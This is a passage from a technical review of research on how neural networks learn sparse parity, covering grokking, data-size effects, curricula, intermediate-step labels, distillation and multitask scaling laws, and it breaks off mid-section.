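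The relation assumes that the network's features hardly change while the examples accumulate. It also counts neurons after making all their weights positive. For networks with weights of both signs, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of n. It is an open question whether such networks can learn with that much less effective width, and Singh and colleagues conjecture that typical training can't exploit the difference.

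Their experiments were small, with k = 3 and 5 to 11 inputs, so there were at most 165 candidate sets. They added up an estimate of effective width over the training steps until the network learned the task. The total grew roughly like n², as the theory predicts. But n² increases less than fivefold over this range, so other growth rates are hard to rule out. The estimate is also only an upper bound on effective width.

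In a further experiment with 10 inputs, networks with a larger effective width fit their training examples faster, roughly in proportion to that width. Accuracy on new examples also improved faster at first, but past a certain width the shortest learning times began to rise again. Singh and colleagues suggest that the second layer fits the training set so quickly that little error remains to guide the first layer toward the relevant bits. Runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the predicted tradeoff. Weight decay may explain why Edelman and colleagues, who used it throughout their main experiments, saw no such harm from width.

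## Repeated training on a limited dataset

A network that trains on the same examples many times can fit them without learning the rule behind them. Whether it later learns the rule depends on how many examples it has and how its weights change after it fits them.

### Three outcomes as the dataset shrinks

Barak and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 100 neurons on fixed datasets of various sizes, using SGD with batches of 32. On large datasets, the training and test errors fell together. On smaller ones, the networks grokked, meaning that the training error reached zero early but the test error fell only much later. On the smallest datasets, the networks never learned the parity.

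Grokking therefore happens when the data are barely sufficient. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern and described it as a tradeoff between data and time, because the smallest sufficient datasets required many more training steps.

With 1,000 training examples, a chance correlation with the label is typically about 0.03. A network with thousands of weights can combine enough of these correlations to fit every training label without learning the rule.

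Weight decay affects how small the dataset can be. Once the hinge loss is zero on every training example, only weight decay still changes the weights. It shrinks them until some of the losses become positive and the loss gradient is nonzero again. This favors solutions that fit the training set with less total weight, such as the parity, which needs only a few neurons.

Barak and colleagues found that stronger weight decay let networks learn from smaller datasets, but too much made training fail. The update rule given earlier suggests why training fails. Under a steady gradient of size g, a weight settles at about ηg/λ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If λ is large and the signal on the relevant bits is weak, the weights on those bits never grow enough to strengthen the signal.

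### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked at which neurons determine a network's predictions before and after grokking. They trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3. Each network had about 42 parameters per training example, more than enough to memorize the labels.

At various points in training, they removed as many neurons as they could without changing the predictions, starting with the smallest. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large share of the network. When the test error fell, the number of neurons needed dropped by orders of magnitude, and in five runs the final counts were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

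They then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the test error fell, their weights were about as large on average as those of the other neurons. Then their weights grew rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank. At that point, the small group alone began to reproduce the full network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues conclude that grokking is a competition between two largely separate parts of the network, a dense part that fits the training set and a sparse part that computes the parity.

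The final neuron counts are a clue to how the sparse part works, though they don't establish what the neurons compute. A parity of three bits can be computed with eight neurons, each switching on for one of the eight possible settings of the relevant bits. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do it with six. The zigzag method described earlier would need only four, counting one neuron with a constant output, but none of the runs ended with four.

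The evidence for competition is also correlational. The few neurons grow as test error falls, and Merrill and colleagues think this growth probably causes the fall, but they did not intervene on the growth to check. Their test set had only 100 examples, so an accuracy near 50% varies by about five percentage points by chance, which could hide a slow early improvement. The results held with a tenth of the weight decay and with k = 4.

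The dense part may also do more than memorize. In a separate experiment on modular addition, a Transformer's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs that appear in the training set with the two numbers swapped. On division, where the order matters, accuracy at the same stage was near zero.

### Gradual features, sudden predictions

If the sparse solution suddenly becomes dominant, it might also form suddenly. *Two Speeds of Learning* tested this by separating the last layer of a network, the readout, from the layers before it. The experiments covered modular addition, combining permutations, and parity with the same n and k that Merrill and colleagues used.

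One measure was how robustly the hidden layer separates the labels. The procedure randomly projects the hidden layer's outputs into fewer dimensions and finds the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the labels at least half of the time. A lower number means better features. Across all tasks and architectures, 5% to 50% of the total decrease in this number on test examples, and 20% to 80% on training examples, came before test accuracy began to rise.

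A second measure compared how well the hidden features would guide the readout toward the correct labels on training examples versus test examples. The advantage for training examples usually peaked after the network had fitted its training set and before grokking began, then faded. This advantage was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

These results are compatible with competing subnetworks, but they suggest that useful features may form earlier than the size of the weights indicates. Merrill and colleagues measured the size of each neuron's weights, but those weights can align with the relevant bits without growing. Useful features could therefore form gradually in neurons that are still too small to affect the predictions, while the change in which neurons determine the output happens suddenly.

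*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reduces this competition to a simple model. The output is

u·v·x⁽¹⁾ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where x⁽¹⁾ is the useful feature and the z's are nuisance features that can fit the training set. The gradient on u is proportional to v and the gradient on v to u, so if both start small, the useful term grows slowly at first. The nuisance weights have no such handicap. However, the model starts with the useful feature already available, so it leaves out the search for the relevant bits, which is the hard part of sparse parity.

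### Optimizers that shorten the delay

The length of the delay also depends on the optimizer. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* splits the first layer's gradient matrix into a sum of patterns, some much stronger than others, and gives them all the same strength before taking the step. The table shows how long training took to reach 95% accuracy.

| Task | Epochs, SGD | Epochs, equalized | Seconds, SGD | Seconds, equalized |
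|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 400, k = 2 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| n = 100, k = 3 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| n = 50, k = 4 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in epochs because decomposing the matrix makes each epoch four to six times slower. An approximation that needs less computation was faster still with a well-chosen setting, but at k = 4 one setting never reached 95%. Neither did a simpler method that only rescales the columns of the matrix.

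The method changes the gradient but not weight decay. The long wait under plain SGD therefore depends on how slowly SGD moves along the weaker patterns in the gradient, not just on how long weight decay takes to wear down a memorized solution. The theory behind the method covers only a linear problem with two features, though, and equalizing doesn't always help. Muon, which is based on a similar idea, did slightly worse than SGD with momentum in Zhang and Liu's tests on parities of order 10 and 11.

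### When less data trains faster

Although smaller datasets slowed training in the results above, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that they can also speed it up. They trained two-layer networks on parities with n = 20 and k = 6, computing each gradient over the entire dataset. Training took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 steps with all 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs.

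They estimate that using the smaller dataset reduces computation by a factor of about 100. Most of the reduction comes from the dataset's size, since a step on 64 times fewer examples takes 64 times less computation. Surprisingly, training on the smaller dataset also took fewer steps, even though its gradients were less accurate.

In principle, a single exact gradient over all inputs reveals the relevant bits. But at k = 6 the signal is so small that using it directly would require a learning rate on the order of n^k, or 64 million for n = 20. Liu and colleagues say numerical precision and the behavior of the second layer make this infeasible.

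They considered three existing explanations and rejected each of them:

- **More powerful queries.** With some kinds of data, reusing a batch lets SGD go beyond correlations with the label and make more general statistical queries, which can be more powerful. For parity this makes no difference, because every query reduces to a correlation with the label, as shown earlier. Both datasets were also reused equally often, once per step.
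- **Less noisy gradients.** Repeating examples can reduce the variation between batches. But these runs had no batches, so the gradient had no such variation with either dataset.
- **Biased inputs.** In a small sample, each bit is +1 slightly more or less than half of the time, and deliberately biased inputs are known to make parity easier. With 16,384 examples, a typical bias is under 1%, and the resulting signal shrinks exponentially with k.

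Liu and colleagues also tested the third explanation. Training still sped up when they chose small datasets in which every bit was perfectly balanced. It sped up much less when they drew fresh examples with the same biases as a small dataset, unless that dataset had fewer than about 32 examples.

### A head start for the output layer

Their own explanation is that the gradient on a neuron's first-layer weights is multiplied by its output weight, which starts out small, so the neuron learns slowly until its output weight has grown.

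The output weight grows in proportion to the correlation between the neuron's output and the label. Averaged over all inputs, this correlation is tiny. In a sample of m examples, chance adds a correlation of about 1/√m, which is larger for smaller datasets. Because training reuses the same examples at every step, the chance correlation keeps pushing the output weight in the same direction, and the weight grows quickly. This makes the first layer learn faster, although the chance correlation is unrelated to the relevant bits.

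Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for k = 2 and neurons that square their weighted sum. The sign of the output weight doesn't matter in this case because, as in Glasgow's proof, neurons of either kind are useful. Training has two phases, first on m examples, with m between n and n², and then on the full distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed is

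(n·m)^(1/4) with the small dataset first, or √r without it

where r is the width. For n = 100, m = 1,000 and r = 1,000,000, these are about 18 and 1,000.

The theorem doesn't cover the main experiment, which had k = 6 and far more than n² = 400 examples. In the theorem's formula, the advantage of the small dataset grows with the network's width because wider networks start with smaller output weights, but the measured advantage was greatest in narrow networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that very wide networks rely more on their fixed starting features, so faster learning in the first layer matters less.

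Liu and colleagues found much better support for the explanation by training first on a small dataset with random labels, then switching to the large dataset with correct ones. Random labels contain no information about S, but the speedup was comparable to the one from a small dataset with correct labels. The output layer also grew relative to the first layer at about the same rate in both cases. So the small dataset helps by changing the sizes of the weights, not by teaching the network anything about the parity.

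If that is right, adjusting the layers directly should also work, and it did. With smaller starting weights in the first layer and larger ones after it, networks trained on all the inputs matched those trained on the small dataset. A much higher learning rate for the first layer had nearly the same effect. But finding the right values took a large search, whereas networks trained on the small dataset were much less sensitive to them.

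The speedup was larger in deeper networks and on harder tasks. It doesn't appear in linear regression, and Liu and colleagues doubt that it would be visible in training on ordinary web text, which already contains many near-duplicates.

### Transformers and simpler networks

Paren found a similar effect in Transformers, again with about half the bits relevant. Each run had 10,000 steps with batches of 256. The networks without attention generally did better with more examples. The Transformer did best with 8,000 examples and worse with more. The table shows its accuracy on 18 bits. In the last two columns, the number of steps grows with the dataset, so each example appears about 320 times.

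| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

The training accuracies show two different kinds of failure. In 10,000 steps, the Transformer memorized the dataset of 2,400 examples but didn't begin to fit the one of 80,000. It learned the 80,000 examples perfectly when given ten times as many steps, so it had failed on the larger dataset only because the training was too short. The row for 8,000 examples has the same number of steps under both schedules, so the five-point difference in its test accuracy gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

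Paren argues that some of the slowdown remains even when the number of steps grows with the dataset. On 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000. But test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. Much of the higher training accuracy on the smaller dataset was therefore memorization, so this is weak evidence that more data slows learning of the parity itself.

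Starting with a small subset of the data helped, as it did in Liu and colleagues' two-phase training. With 80,000 examples, the best of three schedules used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of the steps.

The simpler networks were more sensitive than the Transformer to wrong labels, but less sensitive to the number of bits in the parity. Larger datasets widened both differences.

It is unclear how much of this is due to attention. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the simpler networks and a third of their learning rate. Unlike them, it also used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both techniques are standard ways to prevent memorization, so they could explain much of its tolerance for wrong labels. Paren chose the sizes so that both architectures would succeed on some tasks and fail on others, and presents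 the comparison as a way to study their differences, not to rank them.

The Transformer's trouble with fresh data may also depend on its settings. Attention scores come from two weight matrices, and Liu and colleagues found that Transformers trained on fresh parity examples did best when both matrices started at eight times their usual size. This multiplies the initial scores by 64 and makes attention much more selective from the start. Networks trained on a small dataset repeated 100 times needed only a factor of two. Normalizing the vectors that go into the scores nearly closed the gap on parity but made learning worse on modular addition. Paren suggests instead that more varied data lower the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, and leaves testing this to future work.

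### The dip in success with more data

Edelman and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2023. In some of their experiments, adding examples made networks less likely to succeed or slower to do so. They call this "sample-wise double descent", after a known pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as the dataset grows. The usual explanation for that pattern is overfitting, which is worst when the network has just enough capacity to fit its training set.

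The later results suggest slow training as another explanation for the dip. The dip disappeared in wider networks, and Liu and colleagues also found that small datasets helped most in narrow ones. Both studies trained two-layer ReLU networks without Adam, so the same imbalance between layers could affect both. Training accuracy would help distinguish the explanations, because a network that overfits gets its training labels right, unlike one that is merely slow. Repeating the runs in the dip with larger starting weights in the output layer would be a more direct test. The dip should shrink or disappear if slow growth of that layer is the cause.

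## Inputs and intermediate answers that make parity easier

The methods described so far all use uniformly random inputs and one label per example. Under these conditions, a partly correct guess about which bits are relevant scores no better than a wrong one. If this lack of partial clues makes parity hard, adding some should make it easy. The clues can come from the inputs, from extra terms in the label, or from answers to intermediate steps, but sometimes only someone who already knows the relevant bits could provide them.

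### Biased inputs

A person who could set the switches in the light-bulb puzzle would need only n + 1 trials, one to note whether the bulb is on and one for each switch, flipped in turn to see whether it toggles the bulb. Random settings prevent this because about half of the switches change from one record to the next. If most switches stay in the same position, something close to this method becomes possible.

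Even a moderate bias in the input bits makes parity easier to learn. Suppose k = 3 and every bit has a mean of 0.5, so it is +1 three quarters of the time. For a relevant bit, y·x_i is the product of the other two relevant bits, which averages 0.5² = 0.25. For an irrelevant bit, y·x_i is a product of four bits, which averages 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. With uniform inputs, both averages would be zero.

The irrelevant bits get a nonzero value only because they and the label both tend to be positive. The label averages 0.125 and the bit 0.5, and their product is 0.0625. Subtracting it leaves 0.1875 for a relevant bit and exactly zero for an irrelevant one. For a general mean μ, the difference is

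μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

This difference doesn't depend on n, so the number of examples needed to find the relevant bits grows only like log n. But it shrinks as k grows. At k = 10 and μ = 0.5 it is 0.0015, and raising μ to 0.9 increases it to 0.07.

However, *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) reports that fully connected networks trained only on strongly biased inputs quickly reach zero training loss but still make errors on uniform inputs. This may be because a simpler rule fits the biased data almost perfectly. With k = 5 and a mean of 0.98, two or more relevant bits are −1 in only about one example in 1,000. The rule "answer −1 if any relevant bit is −1" is therefore right 99.9% of the time on these inputs, but only 53% of the time on uniform ones. The network therefore needs a second phase of training on less biased inputs.

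### A curriculum from mixed data

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies datasets in which a small fraction ρ of the inputs are biased towards +1 and the rest are uniform. Its curriculum trains on the biased inputs first and then on the whole dataset. It identifies the biased inputs by counting −1s, which doesn't require knowing S. When n = 100 and the biased coordinates have mean 0.98, the cutoff is a count of 25. A biased input typically has about one −1, and fewer than one uniform input in a million falls below the cutoff.

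In the experiments, a network with four hidden layers learned a parity of order 5 on 100 bits. The curriculum saved the most data when 1% of the inputs were biased. Without the curriculum, a network given few biased inputs needed about a million examples, roughly the same number as with purely uniform inputs. The curriculum also made the order of the parity matter much less, and 100,000 examples were enough for every order tested. When half of the inputs were biased, ordinary training already worked well and the curriculum slowed learning down.

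Abbe and colleagues also prove that if ρ is below about n^(−4) and k is at least 6, a two-layer network with the curriculum learns in about n steps, while noisy SGD without it needs at least about n² steps on any fully connected network of similar size. But the lower bound applies only to batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, or about 10^16 when n = 100, so the experiments are better evidence that the curriculum helps in practice.

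This method only requires data that include some inputs with few −1s, and whoever collects the data doesn't have to know which bits matter.

### Inputs with correlated bits

An earlier proof, in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), relied on an input distribution that helps much more. Half of the examples had uniformly random inputs. In the other half, the relevant bits were either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits stayed random. If k is odd, the label in this half equals every relevant bit, so over the whole dataset each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, while the irrelevant bits have none.

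They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns this task, whereas a linear classifier on fixed features needs either the number of features or the size of its weights to grow exponentially with k. Their guarantee for the network requires n to be at least on the order of k^10, which is about 280 million for k = 7.

The result separates trained networks from fixed features, but it is only weak evidence about searching for unknown bits, because whoever generates the inputs has to know S. S can even be found from the inputs without labels, since two relevant bits agree 75% of the time and any other pair only 50%.

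Correlations between inputs can also arise naturally. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026), the n inputs form a fixed number of clusters, and each cluster consists of noisy copies of one hidden bit. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity. Cornacchia and Massoulié give genes as an example, since large groups of them may respond to the same few biological processes.

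Suppose there are four equal clusters and each copy is wrong 10% of the time. A neuron with standard random weights, whose variance is 1/n, computes a sum in which each hidden bit contributes about 0.4 and the noise about 0.6, regardless of n. The neuron behaves as if it had four noisy inputs instead of n, so its gradient signal doesn't shrink as n grows.

Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that the number of examples needed grows only as a power of log n. They assume that no cluster is much weaker than the others, and they train the two layers separately, using a polynomial activation whose degree is at least 2 to the power of the number of clusters. Redundancy already in the data makes this problem easier. Standard sparse parity has no such redundancy, because each relevant bit appears only once.

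### Labels with lower-order terms

A network can also learn the relevant bits one after another if the label contains simpler terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four bits:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- x₁x₂x₃x₄

The first target is a staircase, in which each term adds one new bit to the term before it. The bit x₁ correlates with the label on its own, so the network learns it first. Once a neuron has a large weight on x₁, its on/off state depends on x₁ and can cancel x₁ from the term x₁x₂, which leaves a signal on x₂. The network then finds x₃ and x₄ in the same way. The second target has no such steps, so the network has to find all four bits together.

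The leap measures this difference. For any ordering of the parities in a target, we can count how many new bits each parity adds and take the maximum. The leap is the smallest such maximum over all orderings. The staircase has a leap of 1, and a single parity of order k has a leap of k.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD on ordinary networks needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1. At n = 100, that is on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single parity. The conjecture excludes certain exceptional choices of the terms' weights. They prove a version for some targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD.

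They also trained a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs on a sum of four parities, of orders 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing all the bits of the one before. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new term. The largest leap was 5, from order 9 to order 14, so the conjecture predicts on the order of n⁴, or 100 million, steps. Learning the parity of order 14 alone would take about n¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

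The effect of biased inputs has the same explanation, as *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) points out. If a bit has a mean of 0.5, write it as 0.5 + z, where z averages zero. The parity of three such bits is then

0.125 + 0.25(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 0.5(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃

which has a leap of 1. Biased inputs thus turn a single parity into a staircase without any change to the labels. With uniform inputs, the lower-order terms have to be part of the task already, because nobody could add them to the labels without knowing the relevant bits.

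### Answers to intermediate steps

Providing the answers to intermediate steps helps the most. To compute a parity of order 8, one can multiply the relevant bits in pairs, multiply the four results in pairs, and then multiply the last two. A parity of order k takes k − 1 multiplications, arranged in a binary tree. If the training data include the result of every multiplication, the network only has to learn parities of order 2.

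With n = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 candidate sets. The tree has 31 multiplications, and each combines two of at most 94 earlier values, so there are at most 4,371 possible pairs for each multiplication. A learner that tested the pairs for each multiplication separately would check fewer than 140,000 in total.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that such intermediate labels make an otherwise infeasible parity learnable. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, learning parities on half of the input bits. The number of training steps grows polynomially with n when the labels are provided, whereas full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps without them.

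They also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model. It easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. Their theory extends to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, if the training data include the result of every elementary step. For parity, the number of these labels per example grows in proportion to n. They leave open whether a fixed number would be enough.

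Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer Transformer can learn parities faster when it writes out intermediate results before its answer, as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning. During training, each step receives the correct results of the earlier steps instead of the model's own, a method known as teacher forcing. One gradient update on slightly more than n² examples is then enough to learn the parity for any k that is a power of 2.

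The update works because the product of two values and their correct result is always 1, while other products of three values average nearly zero. The gradient therefore raises the attention on the two correct positions more than on any others. A fixed function then turns the average of the two values into their product, so the model doesn't have to learn to multiply.

Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil every later step. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ k updates are still enough to learn the parity if the model also runs on extra unlabeled inputs and blocks later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The training loss still uses the correct answer to every step.

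In the experiments with 64 bits and k = 32, both methods solved the task. A model trained only on the final label learned nothing, and one trained on the intermediate labels without either safeguard improved on some steps but never on the final answer.

With teacher forcing, the average loss over all steps fell steadily after an initial delay, but the loss on the final answer dropped only near the end. The intermediate labels therefore made progress visible that the final answer's loss did not show. The late drop is expected because errors build up in a long product, as they do in Gaussian elimination with wrong labels. With 95% accuracy on each of the 31 multiplications, and independent errors, the final answer would be right only 52% of the time.

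Kim and Suzuki also prove a lower bound on the number of steps needed to train without intermediate labels, but it is weak for realistic amounts of data. With about n^(11+ε) examples, the bound is only slightly more than n^(ε/4) steps, or about three steps at n = 64 and ε = 1. The failed training runs are stronger evidence that training without these labels is hard.

In all of these results, whoever writes the intermediate labels has to know the relevant bits. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reduces the need for these labels by letting the model form its own intermediate representations while training it on the parities of longer and longer groups of bits. This model did much better than one trained on the same kind of curriculum without these representations, but someone still has to label the shorter parities.

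### Learning to skip the steps

Once a model can compute a parity step by step, further training can teach it to answer without writing out the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a Transformer with log₂ k layers. The intermediate results form a tree, and training begins with all of them visible. Each later stage replaces one more level of the tree with zeros, starting from the bottom, and the next layer learns to compute the missing results internally. Each of the log₂ k stages uses slightly more than n² new examples. After the last stage, the model needs only the input bits and gives its answer in a single pass.

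In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, the loss jumped each time another level disappeared, then quickly fell back to near zero. The final model was 100% accurate on validation examples. The design provides a good deal of help besides the labels. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, a mask controls which positions each step can use, and rounding the weights keeps finished layers from changing. These features build in the structure of the solution without revealing S.

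*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer Transformer that loses one intermediate step at a time. In experiments on related tasks, such as adding a long series of numbers modulo a fixed number, models became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution as they learned to skip more steps. With the number of parameters fixed, wide models learned to skip steps more reliably than deep ones, so models don't necessarily assign one step to each layer as in Huang and colleagues' construction.

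### Revealing part of a solution

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* introduces AdaBack, a method that shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing the rest. AdaBack reveals less of the solution the next time if the model succeeds often enough on that example, and more if it fails.

The test task was a chain of 16 parities. For each input bit, the model writes an arbitrary bit and then the parity of three bits: the input bit, the arbitrary bit and the previous parity. A random answer in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being fully correct, so a model that starts by guessing almost never receives the full reward. If AdaBack reveals everything except the last step, a guess succeeds half the time. The model can then learn the steps one by one, from last to first.

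*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports that a language model with about a billion parameters learned the task from 1,024 training examples in under 700 iterations. The same model, trained first on the full solutions and then by ordinary reinforcement learning, never earned more than the small reward for using the right format. A method that revealed parts of the solutions without adapting to the model's progress took more than 16,000 iterations to reach a reward of 0.8 out of 1.

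AdaBack needs a complete worked solution for every training example and an automatic way to check answers. On mathematics problems, it did not help models that had already seen most types of problem in earlier training.

### Learning from a half-trained teacher

A larger network trained on the same parity can also provide clues. In distillation, a small network, the student, trains on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A fully trained teacher helps little here because its outputs match the labels the student already has. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* that a half-trained teacher can help much more.

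A teacher with 50,000 neurons learned to compute the parity of 6 out of 100 input bits. Copies of it were saved at the beginning, middle and end of the sudden rise in its accuracy, after 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Students with 100 neurons each learned from one of these copies for a million steps, then from the final teacher. Only those that started with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy.

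During the sudden rise, the teacher's outputs correlate with individual relevant bits, and the correlations fade once the teacher has learned the parity. The students therefore learn from the teacher's mistakes which bits matter. The experiments converted the teacher's outputs into nearly definite yes/no answers, so this information didn't come from the teacher's degree of confidence.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for fixed k and target error, a student that learns from one well-chosen intermediate copy of the teacher needs about n² examples. A student that learns from the final teacher needs at least about n^(k−1) if the teacher's remaining error is small enough. At n = 100 and k = 6, that is 10,000 examples versus 10 billion, before constants that favor the second. The proof uses large batches and trains the layers in two stages, while the experiments used one example per step.

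This method works without anyone knowing the relevant bits, but the teacher first has to find them without help, which took about ten million steps in this experiment. Distillation therefore makes learning easier only for later networks.

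## Learning many parities at once

The loss on a single parity stays flat and then drops, but the average loss of a large language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, with model size, training data or training time. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden drops. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which is either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently used units first. They tested the idea on a dataset that mixes hundreds of sparse parities.

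### Five hundred tasks in one dataset

In the multitask sparse parity dataset, each input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates which task applies. The label is the parity of that task's relevant bits. For example, if task 2's relevant bits are task bits 2 and 7, the label is their parity whenever the second control bit is on.

The main experiments used 500 tasks, each a parity of order 3 on the same 100 task bits. Michaud and colleagues chose each task's relevant bits at random, so the labels for one task contain no information about the relevant bits of another. The frequency of task j follows a power law:

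p_j is proportional to j^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.4, the most common task makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000, so a batch of 20,000 contains only about one example of the rarest task.

The gradient signal for a task comes only from examples of that task. If the tasks don't interfere, a task that appears half as often should therefore take about twice as long to learn.

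### How sudden drops add up to a power law

Suppose that α = 1 and there are infinitely many tasks, so that their frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose also that the network learns the first task suddenly after 1,000 steps. Guessing a yes/no label gives a loss of one bit, so the total loss in bits equals the share of examples that belong to tasks not yet learned.

| Task | Share of examples | Steps until learned | Total loss afterwards |
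|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 1,000 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 4,000 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9,000 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 16,000 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 25,000 | 0.110 |

The first few drops are still visible in the total loss. But the model learns task 51 after only 4% more steps than task 50, and learning it lowers the remaining loss by only about 2%. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the later drops blend into what looks like a straight line.

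For a general α, the loss after the network has learned the first q tasks is proportional to

sum of j^(−(α+1)) over all j > q ≈ q^(−α)/α

To turn this into a prediction, one has to know how q depends on the available resources. Michaud and colleagues make a simple assumption for each resource, supposing that the others are plentiful:

| Limiting resource | Assumption | Tasks learned grow like | Loss falls like |
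|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Each task needs the same number | N | N^(−α) |
| Training steps, T | Learning time is proportional to 1/p_j | T^(1/(α+1)) | T^(−α/(α+1)) |
| Training examples, m | Each task needs the same number of its own examples | m^(1/(α+1)) | m^(−α/(α+1)) |

In the example with α = 1, the loss should fall like 1/√T, so four times as many steps should halve it. Between 4,000 and 16,000 steps it falls from 0.240 to 0.135, already close to the predicted 0.120.

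### Curves for single tasks and for the total

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using Adam for 200,000 steps. They varied the width from 10 to 500 neurons. In separate runs on fixed datasets, they varied the number of examples from 10,000 to 5 million.

As expected, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly. Varying network width or dataset size produced the same pattern. Each task had a threshold below which networks didn't learn it at all and above which they did. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The results for width were noisier, possibly because the starting weights affect which tasks a small network learns.

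The total loss followed approximate power laws, but the exponents often differed from the predicted ones. For training steps at α = 0.4, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Part of the reason is that rare tasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time grew like p_j^(−0.81), so a task ten times as rare took only about 6.5 times as long. Using this growth rate in the derivation raises the predicted exponent to 0.35, which still leaves more than half of the gap. The limited number of tasks probably explains some of the rest, because the loss falls faster than a power law when the network has few tasks left to learn.

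On fixed datasets, the loss also fell faster than predicted when α was small, although the number of tasks learned grew as predicted. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to stopping each run when its average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned all the tasks it could.

### A model with one function per skill

The quantization model assumes that learning is sudden without deriving it from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, fill this gap with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its output is

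f(x) = sum over tasks j of a_j · b_j · g_j(x)

Here g_j is a skill function, which equals the correct parity when control bit j is on and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the weights a_j and b_j. Their product R_j is the strength of skill j, and it has to grow from almost zero to 1.

With squared error, very small steps and a suitable unit of time, the weights for one skill follow

da/dt = p·b·(1 − ab) and db/dt = p·a·(1 − ab)

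Each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start equal, then

dR/dt = 2p·R·(1 − R)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, where R₀ is the strength at the start:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1)·e^(−2pt))

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a model that has one weight per skill. In that model, the strength of a skill that starts at zero is 1 − e^(−pt), which rises immediately, with no plateau. The two-weight model also separates the skills more in time. Suppose one skill is four times as frequent as another and R₀ is 0.001 for both. When the frequent skill reaches 99% of its full strength, the rarer one is at 1.7% in the two-weight model, compared with 68% in the one-weight model.

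The exponents for steps, examples and parameters agree with those of Michaud and colleagues. Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for computation, defined as the number of parameters N times the number of steps T. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train the model just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has room for. That requires T to grow like N^(α+1), so computation grows like N^(α+2), and the loss falls like computation to the power −α/(α+2).

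### How well it predicted real networks

To compare the model with real training, Nam and colleagues used a two-layer network on five parities of order 3 with 32 task bits. The model needed three adjustments, one for each resource:

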